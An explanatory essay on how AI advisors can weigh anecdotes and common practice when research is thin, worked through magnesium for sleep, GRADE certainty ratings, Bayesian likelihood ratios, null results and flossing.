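# How AI advisors should weigh lived experience when scientific evidence is thin

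## The problem: many questions, little research, much experience

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude many practical questions: whether a supplement works, how to get a baby to sleep, how many days a week to run, whether to leave a job. An AI assistant acts as an AI advisor when someone asks it what to believe or do. Formal research has settled some of these questions. On many others the research is missing, weak or contradictory, but plenty of people have taken the supplement or raised a baby and formed an opinion. An AI advisor then has to decide how much weight to give their reports. It can err by over-dismissal, giving them less weight than they deserve, or by over-trust, giving them more.

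### Does magnesium help sleep?

Magnesium is a cheap mineral supplement that is popular on social media as a remedy for insomnia and anxiety (Rawji, Peltier and colleagues, 2024, *Examining the Effects of Supplemental Magnesium on Self-Reported Anxiety and Sleep Quality*). Someone who has slept badly for a month might ask an AI advisor whether it works.

The advisor could reply that there is no evidence, but that is literally false, because researchers have run a dozen or so trials. It could reply that many people find magnesium helps, which is true but nearly useless, since many people who take a dummy pill find that it helps too. Or it could say what each source supports, for example: "It might help a little. In a trial of about 150 people, both groups reported better sleep after a month, and those taking magnesium improved slightly more than those taking a dummy capsule. Many people say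 it helps them, but some of them would have slept better anyway. It's cheap, so trying it for a month is reasonable, though it's best to check with a doctor or pharmacist first if you have kidney disease or take other medicines. If you keep sleeping badly, cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia has much stronger evidence behind it."

The trial in that answer is real. In *Magnesium Bisglycinate Supplementation in Healthy Adults Reporting Poor Sleep*, Schuster, Cycelskij and colleagues (2025) gave 155 adults in Germany either 250 mg of magnesium a day or an identical-looking placebo for four weeks. On a 28-point insomnia scale, scores fell by 3.9 points with magnesium and by 2.3 with placebo. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). There was no significant difference on any of the secondary measures, which included fatigue, stress and a second insomnia questionnaire.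 So magnesium may slightly reduce insomnia, but the effect appeared on only one of several questionnaires.

The people on placebo reported sleeping better. Any of them who credited the capsule were right that their sleep had improved but wrong about the cause.

### Kinds of experience and kinds of study

Lived experience is what a person knows from having gone through something. Someone who sleeps badly knows better than any researcher how their nights felt. An anecdote is a report of one or a few experiences that nobody collected systematically, such as a friend's remark that magnesium fixed their sleep. Common practice is what many people in a trade, family or culture do and believe works. They learned it by doing it and passed it on. A baker who judges dough by its feel is relying on common practice.

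A randomised trial assigns people to treatments by chance, so the groups differ only by treatment and luck. Schuster and colleagues could therefore attribute the extra 1.6 points only to magnesium or luck. An observational study records what happens to people without assigning their treatment, and the people who choose a treatment are rarely like the people who don't.

Magnesium shows how this can mislead in either direction. People with magnesium-rich diets may sleep better because they also have other good habits, such as daily exercise, as the sleep physician Muhammad Rishi told National Geographic. That would make magnesium look better than it is. Supplements can look worse than they are. Stadie, Heinzer and Marques-Vidal (2026), in *Magnesium supplements, sleep quality, and nocturnal leg cramps*, followed residents of Lausanne and found that magnesium users had more night cramps or restless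 legs than non-users, with a trend towards poorer sleep. The magnesium probably didn't cause this. It is more likely that people who have bad nights buy magnesium, since 13.1% of users also took sleep medicines in the first round of data, against 7.2% of non-users. The researchers adjusted for sleep medicines, age and many other factors, but they couldn't adjust for people's reasons for taking magnesium, which weren't recorded.

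### Bayes' rule in odds form

How much should the friend's anecdote count? Probability theory has a standard answer. The prior is the probability given to a claim before new evidence is counted. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule combines them:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

(Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 75% is odds of 3 to 1. "Posterior" just means after counting the evidence.)

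Suppose the advisor starts at even odds that magnesium improves sleep about as much as the German trial measured, rather than not at all. The friend took it for a month and slept much better. The trial gives a rough idea of how often that happens in each case. Schuster and colleagues counted a drop of six points or more as a clinically significant improvement. Of the people who finished the trial, 26 of 69 on magnesium (38%) and 15 of 65 on placebo (23%) improved that much. The likelihood ratio is therefore 38/23, or about 1.6. Odds of 1 to 1 become 1.6 to 1, so the probability that magnesium works rises from 50% to 62%.

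If a friend tried magnesium and noticed no great change, that would also be evidence. The probability of that outcome is 62% if magnesium works and 77% if it doesn't, a ratio of about 0.8, so the advisor's probability that magnesium works would fall from 50% to 45%.

So the anecdote is weak evidence for this question, and even a likelihood ratio of 1.6 is probably too high. The friend knew the capsule was magnesium, whereas the people in the trial did not, and friends are more likely to bring the subject up if they have a success to report. Both make a glowing report more likely even if magnesium does nothing, which pushes the ratio towards 1, the value at which evidence changes nothing. Still, the likelihood ratio determines how much any report counts, whether it comes from a journal or a neighbour, and for other questions the ratio can be far larger.

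Judging whether an advisor handles all this well takes many answers. An advisor is well calibrated if its claims turn out to be true about as often as its stated confidence implies. For example, of a hundred claims it gives 60% confidence, about sixty are true. Nobody can check "there is no evidence" or "many people find it helps" in this way, because neither states a level of confidence.

### No studies, weak studies, conflicting studies

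Evidence is thin when formal research is absent, too small or weak to settle a question, or conflicting. These three cases call for different handling, and magnesium provides an example of each.

Internet advice favours the glycinate form of magnesium over citrate or oxide. *Magnesium for sleep*, an article by Slumber Studios, a company that makes bedtime audio, reports finding no trial that compares these forms for sleep. Someone who has tried two forms and prefers one therefore has no study to check that preference against. Their report may be poor evidence, but it could easily be the best available.

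Weak studies pose a different problem, because they produce numbers that people repeat. One often-repeated claim is that magnesium helps people fall asleep 17 minutes sooner. It comes from *Oral magnesium supplementation for insomnia in older adults* (Mah and Pitre, 2021), which found three trials with 151 participants in total. The 17-minute figure is based on only two of those trials, with 55 people. In the third and largest, scores on a sleep questionnaire improved by 4.1 points on placebo and 3.4 on magnesium. None of the three trials reported how it had randomised people, and only one reported on side effects. All 12 of its volunteers had soft stools, according to Slumber Studios. Mah and Pitre rated the certainty of the evidence (how confident one can be that an estimated effect is near the true one) as low to very low. They still thought the trials might support trying something so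 cheap and easy to buy. This is a sensible way to treat a weak study, which can be a reason to try something low-risk but doesn't justify promising people that they will fall asleep 17 minutes sooner.

Trials also sometimes disagree outright. Schuster and colleagues cite an earlier review in which two trials found that magnesium improved sleep and three found no significant effect, with 247 participants in all. Such a conflict can be noise from small samples, or it can mean that the treatment works for some people and not for others. In the German trial, people who reported eating less magnesium improved more on the supplement, though the correlation was weak and came from a single unvalidated question about diet. If the effect does vary between people, the average result is a poor guide to any one person, and that person's own experience with the treatment becomes more informative.

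### How common thin evidence is

Magnesium might be an unrepresentative example. The best check comes from Cochrane, an international network whose reviewers gather the trials on a medical question and grade the certainty of the combined evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Howick, Koletsi and colleagues (2022) took a random 35% of the Cochrane reviews published between January 2008 and March 2021. The title of their paper describes most treatments in such reviews as "not effective according to high quality evidence". Without the last five words, it would make a much stronger claim than the data support. They kept the 1,567 interventions, from 1,076 reviews, that reviewers had compared with placebo, no treatment or usual care and had graded for certainty.

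| Best certainty grade found | Interventions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High, for the first-listed main outcome | 158 | 10.1% |
| High, for another outcome only | 31 | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 472 | 30.1% |
| Low | 533 | 34.0% |
| Very low | 373 | 23.8% |

Only 87 interventions (5.6%) had high-certainty evidence on the first-listed main outcome, a statistically significant benefit, and reviewers who judged the treatment effective. This headline figure reflects a strict standard, and moderate certainty is often enough for a decision. The bottom two rows better show how thin the evidence is. For 58% of the interventions, the team recorded nothing above low certainty.

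An earlier study of 154 updated reviews, which Howick and colleagues summarise, also found high-quality evidence for main outcomes in 10% of them. The study checked whether the evidence had improved since the reviews' previous versions. According to AusDoc's *Just 1 out of 10 treatments backed by high-quality evidence*, the quality of the evidence "remains low", so waiting for the next update is unlikely to help much.

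The count may make medicine look somewhat worse than it is, because Howick and colleagues left out comparisons between two active treatments, and doctors tend to test a new drug against an established one when the established one works. For everyday questions, though, the count probably makes the evidence look better than it is. Just over half of the interventions were drugs, but drugs supplied 73% of the 87 successes. Roughly 8% of the drugs succeeded, compared with 3% of everything else, a group that includes diet, exercise, surgery and psychological treatment. There were figures on harms for only 37% of the interventions.

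All of these treatments had at least some studies that a reviewer could grade. Others have none, even where the stakes are high. *Antenatal interventions to reduce preterm birth*, a 2014 overview of Cochrane reviews, found insufficient evidence to guide practice for around half of the interventions evaluated, and no randomised trials for several others that might be important.

### Who asks, and about what

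KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026 and found that 32% had used AI for advice about their physical or mental health in the past year. They most often looked up symptoms or conditions, but 19% of all adults had used AI to understand or compare treatments. A second KFF (2026) poll, of 2,480 adults in May, found that 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), based on a Pew Research Center survey that summer, reports that 25% of adults use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms.

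Some of these people do not check the AI's advice with a professional. Among those who had asked AI about their physical health, 58% told KFF that they later followed up with a doctor or other provider, so about four in ten did not. Gallup found that 14% of recent users had skipped a visit to a provider because of the AI's answers.

People also seek out other people's experience. Of those who use social media for health information, 36% told KFF that a major reason was to learn from people with the same condition or similar experiences. An AI advisor that dismisses such reports withholds something many people want, and they can find it elsewhere with nobody to help them weigh it.

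People ask AI advisors for guidance on much more than health. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, sorted about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health and wellness made up 27%, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. The rest included parenting, legal trouble, ethics and spirituality. Claude's users are not a cross-section of the public, and the study left out general requests for information, so it would count "should I take magnesium?" but not "does magnesium help sleep?" The high-stakes questions included infant care, immigration routes and credit card debt, and some people said they were asking an AI because they could not reach or afford a professional.

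Most measured cases of experience proving right or wrong come from medicine, because medicine has trials to check experience against. Bayes' rule also applies to other subjects, but the likelihood ratios differ. A carpenter finds out quickly when a glued joint fails, and a placebo effect can't make the joint hold, so a carpenter's report about glue may deserve far more trust than a report from someone who takes magnesium for sleep. Someone who is glad they changed careers has made that choice only once and never sees how the other job would have gone.

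## How evidence hierarchies rank research, and where the ranking fails

An evidence hierarchy ranks kinds of evidence by how far people should trust them, usually with randomised trials and reviews of those trials at the top. An AI advisor that answers "there are no trials of that" and stops there is relying on such a hierarchy. The good reasons for the ranking matter a great deal for a question like whether magnesium helps people sleep, but hardly at all for some others.

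### From three levels to GRADE

The Canadian Task Force on the Periodic Health Examination, a panel that judged which routine check-ups were worth doing, set out an early and influential hierarchy in 1979. It ranked randomised trials highest, then observational studies and comparisons between times or places, and the opinions of respected authorities last. The United States Preventive Services Task Force adopted much the same levels in 1988. It allowed dramatic results from uncontrolled trials to count as middle-level evidence, so hierarchies have had an exception for very large effects almost from the start.

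In the 1990s the movement for evidence-based medicine, which developed largely at McMaster University in Canada, taught doctors to look up and appraise research instead of deferring to senior colleagues. Researchers have now proposed more than 80 evidence hierarchies for medicine. In 2000 one group set out to replace the competing hierarchies with a common system, GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, more than 120 organisations have endorsed it or use it. Cochrane reviewers use GRADE to rate the certainty of evidence.

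*Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025) reports that GRADE's own guidance had become outdated and badly organised after twenty years of separate papers. Gordon Guyatt, a McMaster physician who helped found both evidence-based medicine and GRADE, led work on a shorter 2025 version called Core GRADE.

### How GRADE works

A rater assesses the evidence for each outcome separately, because the same studies can be good evidence about one outcome and poor evidence about another. If the doctors knew which treatment each patient got, their judgements about who had a mild stroke may be biased, but their count of deaths probably isn't.

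Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty. Evidence from observational studies starts at low, because the people who chose a treatment may differ from the rest in ways that no statistical adjustment catches. The rater then moves the grade down or up for the reasons that GRADEpro's *GRADE Handbook* lists:

| Reason | What the rater looks for | Change in level |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws such as unblinded participants or many dropouts | Down 1 or 2 |
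| Inconsistency | Widely differing results that nobody can explain | Down 1 or 2 |
| Indirectness | People, treatments or outcomes unlike those in the question | Down 1 or 2 |
| Imprecision | A range of plausible effects too wide to settle the question | Down 1 or 2 |
| Publication bias | Signs that unfavourable studies never appeared | Down 1 or 2 |
| Large effect | A risk at least doubled or halved, or changed fivefold | Up 1, or 2 if fivefold |
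| Dose-response | More of the treatment goes with more of the effect | Up 1 |
| Opposing bias | The remaining biases would have hidden the effect | Up 1 |

Opposing bias is the least obvious of the three reasons for raising a grade. The magnesium users in Lausanne seem to have been worse sleepers to begin with. If they had still slept better than non-users, the bias would have hidden part of the benefit, and a rater could trust the finding more. Core GRADE drops this reason and keeps the other two.

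A final grade of very low means that the true effect is probably substantially different from the estimate.

Observational evidence can move up the ranking when the effect is large. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of observational studies in which the odds of sudden infant death were 4.46 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs, with a plausible range of 2.98 to 6.68. This evidence starts at low, and the large effect raises it one level, to moderate. No ethics committee would let researchers assign babies to sleep face down, so moderate may be the best grade possible.

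### Grading the magnesium trial

Suppose a rater wants to know whether a month of magnesium produces a clinically significant improvement in sleep, defined as a six-point drop. In the German trial, 38% of people on magnesium and 23% on placebo improved that much, a difference of 15 people per 100. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) from 1 fewer person per 100 improving on magnesium to 30 more.

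The grade starts at high because this was a randomised trial. The identical-looking placebo helps, but the absence of 21 of the 155 participants from these counts is a borderline concern. The participants were healthy adults who slept badly, so the evidence is direct for similar people but indirect for someone with severe insomnia. The clearest problem is imprecision, because the interval includes the possibility of no effect.

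The rater could go down one level for that, or two. Guyatt answers a similar question in the Q&A on Clarity Research's *Core GRADE* page. In a hypothetical pair of good trials with 2,950 people, the treatment cut deaths by 12%, but the interval ran from a 25% reduction to a 13% increase. Guyatt would go down two levels because he is reluctant to tell people that a treatment "probably" works when it might well be killing some of them. The bad end of the magnesium interval is much milder, so one level seems enough. That leaves moderate certainty, or low if the rater also marks the trial down for its dropouts or for the disagreement among earlier trials. So it is about right to say that magnesium "might help", and too strong to say that it "helps".

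The grade also depends on the exact claim. The gap of 1.6 points between the average scores was only just significant, which implies an interval from just above zero to about 3.2 points. The whole interval lies below six points. So the same trial gives weak evidence that magnesium helps at all and quite strong evidence that its average benefit is smaller than six points. (Some individuals could still gain six points or more.)

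In a higher-stakes case from *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), steroids for pneumonia prevented an estimated 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 6 to 52. Raters would leave the grade unchanged if they considered 5 fewer deaths per 1,000 the smallest benefit that matters, but would lower it if they set that threshold at 10. Readers therefore learn rather little from a grade quoted without the claim it applies to.

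### Case reports, experts and patients

Doctors' reports of single cases or series of cases start at low certainty and nearly always end at very low, because they include nobody who went without the treatment. But a comparison group matters only if the outcome could plausibly have happened anyway. Researchers followed more than 97,000 people after a colonoscopy and found bleeding in 1.64 per 1,000 and a perforated bowel in 0.85 per 1,000. Bowels hardly ever perforate by themselves in a given month, so Guyatt and colleagues count this as high-certainty evidence of harm even though the study had no comparison group.

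Expert opinion was ranked lowest in the 1979 hierarchy. GRADE does not rank it at all, on the grounds that an opinion is an interpretation of evidence and raters should grade the evidence. Schünemann, Zhang and Oxman apply the same distinction to patients in *Distinguishing opinion from evidence in guidelines* (2019). A man who reports that screening found his prostate cancer and that he is alive ten years later is giving evidence, but if he adds that screening saved his life, he is giving an opinion. Similarly, a surgeon's report that none of 100 patients died of their cancer is evidence, while the claim that the operation works is an opinion.

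Evidence hierarchies can include experience, though with little weight. For a guideline on a rare and dangerous clotting disorder, Schünemann and colleagues used a structured form to ask specialists how many patients they had treated and how large the effects seemed. They pooled the answers and graded them as very low-quality evidence, like a case series. They still thought this was better than leaving each doctor to rely on incomplete memories of a few patients. Guideline panels are often less careful. *What does expert opinion in guidelines mean?* examined 2,390 recommendations, 907 of which were labeled "expert opinion". For 91% of those 907, the panels gave no reason for using the label.

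Patients have more authority on which outcomes are worth having. In GRADE, the threshold for an important benefit is supposed to be the smallest benefit that patients would find important. Schünemann and colleagues also look to patients for evidence on what a treatment is like to live with and whether people can keep it up. For example, people in a trial of a diet for lowering blood pressure know whether the diet was tolerable, which their blood pressure readings don't show.

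### Why put trials at the top?

The case for ranking randomized trials above success stories has four premises: people often improve without treatment, expectation changes what they report, people who choose a treatment differ from those who don't, and assigning treatment by chance removes that difference. If all four hold, a trial, unlike a collection of success stories, can separate a treatment's effect from other causes of reported improvement.

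When a problem comes and goes, people improve even without an effective remedy. In the German trial, the placebo group improved on average more than half as much as the magnesium group. This is partly because people try remedies when they feel worst, and a better week usually follows the worst one. But many other problems, such as a severely arthritic hip or a blunt knife, don't get better on their own.

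Expectation mainly biases outcomes that someone has to judge, such as sleep quality, pain and energy, rather than outcomes like death. The direction of the bias also matters. Doctors who know that a patient is taking an extra drug tend to blame it for new symptoms. Guyatt and colleagues describe malaria trials without blinding that found no clear increase in side effects from adding primaquine. The lack of blinding makes that finding more reassuring, since it should have made the drug look worse.

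The hardest premise to escape is that people who choose a treatment differ from other people. A dose-response pattern doesn't rule out those differences as the explanation. Several studies found that the more coffee people drank, the more likely they were to have pancreatic cancer. Smoking produced this pattern, because smokers drank more coffee than nonsmokers and heavier smokers drank more still.

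Random assignment removes those differences only at the start of a trial. Afterwards, people can drop out, guess which treatment they are on, or get extra care. Such flaws sometimes matter a lot. Well-conducted trials of steroids for pneumonia found that the drugs shortened hospital stays by 1.0 day, while flawed trials found 4.4 days. But good and flawed trials of colostrum for premature babies agreed closely, with babies reaching full feeding 4.2 days sooner in the good trials and 3.5 days sooner in the flawed ones.

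Randomisation also can't correct for trials that go unpublished. Guyatt and colleagues cite a study of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 stayed unpublished and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. So a doctor who read every published trial would have found 48 of 51 favourable, although the agency had judged only about half of the 74 positive.

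### Worrall's objection to randomisation

John Worrall, a philosopher of science, attacked the last premise in *Why There's No Cause to Randomize* (2007). People differ in indefinitely many ways that might affect an outcome. Chance assignment would balance each of these on average over endless repetitions of the trial, but researchers run it only once, and some differences will surely be unbalanced in that one trial. Worrall accepts that randomising stops doctors from steering healthier patients towards a favoured treatment. But researchers could prevent that in other ways, such as by deliberately matching the groups.

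The point about imbalance is correct. If half of the 155 people in the magnesium trial were anxious by temperament, the share of anxious people would differ between the two groups by 16 percentage points or more about one time in twenty. With a hundred times as many participants, that threshold would be 1.6 points.

The statistician Stephen Senn replied in *Seven Myths of Randomisation in Clinical Trials* (2013) that a valid conclusion doesn't require balance. However many hidden differences there are, they can mislead only through their combined effect on the outcome, and the spread of results within each group shows how large that effect is likely to be. The p-value already allows for it. If magnesium did nothing, chance assignment would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 5% of the time. I think this reply succeeds. We can't do the same calculation for people who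 chose their own treatment, because nobody knows how likely each person was to choose it. Worrall's argument does still count against treating a single small trial as proof, and against dismissing all evidence that isn't randomised.

### Are hierarchies too crude?

Jacob Stegenga, another philosopher, would abandon the ranking altogether. *Down with the Hierarchies* (2014) argues that ranking studies by method leaves out most of what one needs to know about a particular study and encourages people to ignore everything below the top rank.

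In terms of Bayes' rule, a hierarchy is a rough guide to likelihood ratios, but the ratio depends on the actual result as well as the method. Even on the most favourable assumption about the size of the effect, the magnesium trial's main result would be only about seven times more probable if magnesium worked than if it did nothing. The figures on infant sleeping position are far too extreme for chance to explain, so the only serious doubt is about bias. A parent could reasonably be more confident about sleeping position, which has not been tested in a trial, than about magnesium.

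GRADE can accommodate this, since it lets reviewers rate trials down and observational studies up. This flexibility requires judgement, and review teams differ, for example, on whether one, two or three serious flaws make a study unreliable. On Clarity Research's page, Guyatt tells a reviewer that if a grade seems too high to a thoughtful rater, the rater has applied GRADE wrongly. That is sensible advice, but it means the procedure can't correct a rater whose overall impression is mistaken. GRADEpro acknowledges this and claims only that raters have to make their judgements explicit. Stegenga's objection is strong against a fixed hierarchy but weaker against GRADE, where the remaining problem is that two careful people can disagree.

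### Mechanisms

Most hierarchies give little or no weight to evidence of how a treatment works. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007) that establishing a cause normally requires both evidence that it makes a difference to the outcome and evidence of a mechanism by which it could. Without a mechanism, a correlation may be due to some other factor, as when coffee drinkers had higher rates of cancer because more of them smoked.

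Strictly requiring a known mechanism seems too demanding. Surgeons were right to be confident in ether long before anyone could explain anaesthesia. Plausible mechanisms are also easy to come up with. Magnesium acts on brain receptors involved in sleep, but an enthusiast could tell a similar story about dozens of other supplements, most of which probably do little. Doctors have adopted treatments because they had a plausible mechanism and later had to abandon them.

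Mechanisms are better treated as part of the prior. A well-understood mechanism makes a claim more probable before the trials come in, and a claim that conflicts with established physics or chemistry needs far better trials than usual. This is compatible with mainstream trial methods. *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*, a 1976 paper for people who run trials, endorses combining p-values with prior opinion and knowledge. When an everyday question has no studies, an advisor may have only a mechanism and some experience to go on.

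### Effects too large to need a trial

Some treatments work so well that a trial would be pointless or cruel. Nobody randomised patients to find out whether adrenaline treats anaphylactic shock. *When Are Randomised Trials Unnecessary?* (Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues, 2007) explained this by comparing a treatment's effect (the signal) with the condition's ordinary ups and downs (the noise). If a stable condition changes quickly and dramatically after treatment, the noise can't account for the change. The paper suggested that when a treatment makes an outcome more than ten times as frequent, the effect is very likely to be real.

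Such thresholds rest on simple arithmetic. Suppose a hidden trait triples a person's chance of recovering. Even if everyone who took the treatment had the trait and nobody else did, the trait could make recovery only three times as common among them. To explain a tenfold difference, a hidden trait would have to multiply the chance of recovery by at least ten, and a trait that powerful is hard to overlook.

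A recent candidate is dostarlimab, an immune therapy for a genetically distinctive type of rectal cancer. *A novel trial methodology to test interventions with very large effect sizes* reports that doctors could find no remaining tumour in any of the first 12 patients. Even if half of such patients would have done that well without the drug, the chance of all 12 doing so would be only 1 in 4,096. But a tumour that doctors can no longer find may still return, and according to the 1976 paper on trial design, the first published reports of a better treatment nearly always overstate the benefit.

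In the most famous statement of the objection, the satirical *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge*, Smith and Pell (2003) searched medical databases for randomised trials of parachutes, found none, and invited the most radical defenders of evidence-based medicine to volunteer for one. The satire does refute the claim that there is no evidence without a trial, because there is a great deal of evidence about parachutes. Barthel, Halvachizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Recreational Skydiving*, reviewed more than 62 million jumps and found a fatality rate of 0.0011%, or about one death in 90,000. People who fall from that height without a parachute almost always die, so parachutes cut the risk by a factor of tens of thousands.

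The parachute argument doesn't automatically extend to other remedies. The share of people who improved on magnesium was 1.6 times the share who improved on placebo, a far smaller effect than a parachute's. Luck, expectation and natural recovery could all plausibly explain an improvement of that size, and trials are designed to rule them out. The exemption from needing a trial does cover much craft and household knowledge. Anyone who has freed a stuck jar lid by running it under hot water has seen a stable problem end within a minute, and can recommend the method without a trial.

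### Will it work here?

Fifteen years after the joke, researchers ran the trial. In *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft* (2018), they randomised volunteers to jump with or without a parachute from small, stationary aircraft on the ground, and found no difference in deaths or major injuries.

Randomisation worked in that trial, and the result was true of the jumps it tested, but it would be a mistake to apply it to jumps from a plane in flight. The trial also illustrated a serious problem with recruitment. When people already believe in a treatment, those who most need it may refuse to leave it to chance, so the trial fills up with people who have little to gain. This could easily happen in a trial of methods for getting babies to sleep if the most desperate parents won't risk being assigned to do nothing.

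The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright argued in *Are RCTs the Gold Standard?* (2007) that a good trial can show that a treatment worked for the people in it, but usually doesn't reveal what other conditions the treatment needs to work for somebody else. Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie discuss an example in *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012). A large randomised experiment in Tennessee found that children learned more in small classes, but when California cut class sizes across the state in 1996, the results were disappointing. Schools had to hire thousands of extra teachers in a hurry, many without full qualifications, and find rooms for the new classes.

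GRADE raters can mark evidence down as indirect when the people or setting differ, but a lower grade doesn't identify which conditions are missing. Experience can help with that. In 1996, a head teacher in a crowded California school would have known that it had no spare classrooms, which nobody could have learned from the Tennessee data. Cartwright's argument is not a reason to prefer anecdotes to trials as evidence that something works, because a friend's success also happened to somebody else, and without a comparison group.

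## What "no evidence" can mean

"There is no evidence that it works" can describe a remedy that researchers have tested thoroughly and found useless, or one that nobody has tested. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) criticized a similar confusion in medical journals, where doctors called a trial "negative" when it found no statistically significant difference between two treatments. The label implies that the treatments work equally well, when usually the trial has only failed to show that they differ. Altman and Bland advised anyone who hears that there is no evidence for something to ask first whether there is any information at all.

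An AI advisor that asks this will find itself in one of four situations:

| State of the evidence | What the advisor could say |
|---|---|
| Nobody looked | "I can't find a study comparing magnesium glycinate with citrate for sleep, so research can't tell you which is better." |
| Studies were too small to tell | "Two small trials found no clear difference, but they could easily have missed a useful one." |
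| Good studies found no effect | "Large trials looked for this benefit and would almost certainly have found it. It very probably doesn't work." |
| The only support is informal | "I don't know of a trial, but bakers who do this every day say it works, and they see the result within hours." |

No study covers a supplement that went on sale last week. There may be no study of a baker's trick with dough either, but bakers have tried it thousands of times. *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), a paper on medical fact-checking, proposes letting AI systems use weaker sources such as case reports when trials can't answer the question, as long as they make the weakness clear.

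Which of the four situations applies can matter a lot to a patient. Econlib (2008) relays a story from David Balan, who heard an oncologist say that there was "no evidence" for continuing a course of chemotherapy. Balan asked whether many studies had found no benefit or whether hardly anyone had studied the question. Many such studies would make an overwhelming case for stopping, but if there were few studies, the doctor would have to reason from past patients and from how cancer behaves. Balan thought the oncologist didn't see the difference. The oncologist may still have been right to stop because chemotherapy does known harm, but that is a different reason from a lack of evidence.

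### How much a null result counts

A study's power is its chance of getting a statistically significant result if the effect is real and of a given size. If there is no effect, a study that uses the usual 5% threshold still has a 5% chance of a significant result, and so a 95% chance of a null one. The likelihood ratio follows directly:

likelihood ratio of a null result = (1 − power) / 0.95

So the more likely a study was to find the effect, the more its failure to find it counts against the claim.

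Suppose a nasal spray is supposed to cut the share of people who catch a cold in a month from 20% to 10%. In a trial with 50 people per group, chance alone moves the gap between the groups up or down by about 7 percentage points (one standard deviation). The gap has to reach about 14 points to be significant, and if the true gap is 10 points, it gets that far only 29% of the time. A null result therefore has a 71% probability if the spray works and 95% if it doesn't, a ratio of 0.75. Even odds become 0.75 to 1, so the probability that the spray works falls only from 50% to 43%. Larger trials are much more informative:

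| People per group | Power | Probability that the spray works after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29% | 43% |
| 100 | 52% | 34% |
| 200 | 81% | 17% |
| 500 | 99.4% | 0.6% |

Altman and Bland's title is therefore a little too strong. A null result is always some evidence of absence if the study was more likely to find a significant result with the effect present than with it absent, but that evidence can be negligible. Altman and Bland describe a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins in the gullet. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but recruited 100, which left only a 5% chance of detecting the difference they cared about. A null result was 95% likely whether or not that difference existed, so the likelihood ratio was 0.95/0.95, or 1, and the result provided no evidence about it. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even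 though their confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

Even a trial of 4,000 people can be too small to detect a small effect. *Informed Bayesian Inference for the A/B Test* (2019) reanalyses a trial of progesterone for women who bleed in early pregnancy, in which 74.7% of women on progesterone and 72.5% on placebo had a live birth (p = 0.08). It finds that the evidence favours no effect by only about 2 to 1, which would lower a 50% probability that progesterone works to 33%. A trial of that size has roughly a 30% chance of detecting a gain of two live births per hundred pregnancies, which would matter to most people. The small nasal spray trial has about the same chance of detecting a ten-point gain.

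Trials that are inconclusive individually can also give a clear answer when combined. Altman and Bland cite 24 trials of drugs, mostly streptokinase, that dissolve clots after a heart attack. Only five had statistically significant results, but all 24 together showed a 22% reduction in deaths. If the drugs had done nothing, about one of the 24 would have been significant by chance. Doctors who looked at the trials one at a time saw mostly failures and were slow to appreciate the treatment.

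The opposite mistake is to treat two inconclusive studies as evidence that there is no effect. *Replication of "null results"* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2023) found that large replication projects had counted a replication as successful when both it and the original study had null results. Researchers can almost always meet that standard by keeping both studies small. To show that an effect is absent, they need data that rule out any effect large enough to matter.

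AI models have also confused "not significant" with "no difference". McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, gave 2024 versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude an invented trial in which one group of cancer patients lived 8.2 months on average and the other 7.5. They varied the p-value and asked for the most accurate summary. The first group lived longer on average regardless of the p-value, but with one wording of the question, Claude 3 Sonnet answered "no different" in 1,566 of 3,000 runs. Reminding the models not to rely on a significance threshold didn't help. These models are long out of date, but the test is worth repeating.

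A review that fails to support a treatment usually has not shown that the treatment is useless. *Cochrane systematic reviews as a source of information for practice and trials* covers 852 reviews from 2010 and 2011. In 494 of them (58%), the reviewers concluded that the evidence could neither support nor refute an intervention. In only 139, they concluded that an intervention should not be used or that they could not recommend it. So if an advisor knows only that a Cochrane review failed to support a treatment, its best guess is that the evidence was inconclusive.

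When good studies look for an effect and find none, an advisor should say so plainly. No study can reduce the probability of an effect to zero, and people exploit this when they insist that a link between vaccines and autism has "not been ruled out".

### Flossing

The US government had recommended flossing since 1979, but dropped the advice from its dietary guidelines after the Associated Press asked for the evidence. In August 2016 the news agency published *Medical benefits of dental floss unproven* (Donn, 2016), which looked at 25 studies, most of them comparing brushing alone with brushing and flossing, and found the evidence weak. Some of the studies that dental organisations cited in reply had lasted only two weeks, far too short for a cavity to develop. One had tested 25 people after a single use of floss.

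The 2019 Cochrane review *Home use of devices for cleaning between the teeth* included 15 trials of floss. Flossing may reduce gum inflammation after a month, but the certainty is low, and the plausible effects range from almost nothing to large. The results for plaque were inconsistent. None of the trials measured decay, so they provide no evidence either way on whether flossing prevents it. A later review, *Impact of public health and patient‐centered prevention strategies on periodontitis and caries*, lists no floss trial that measured decay in adults.

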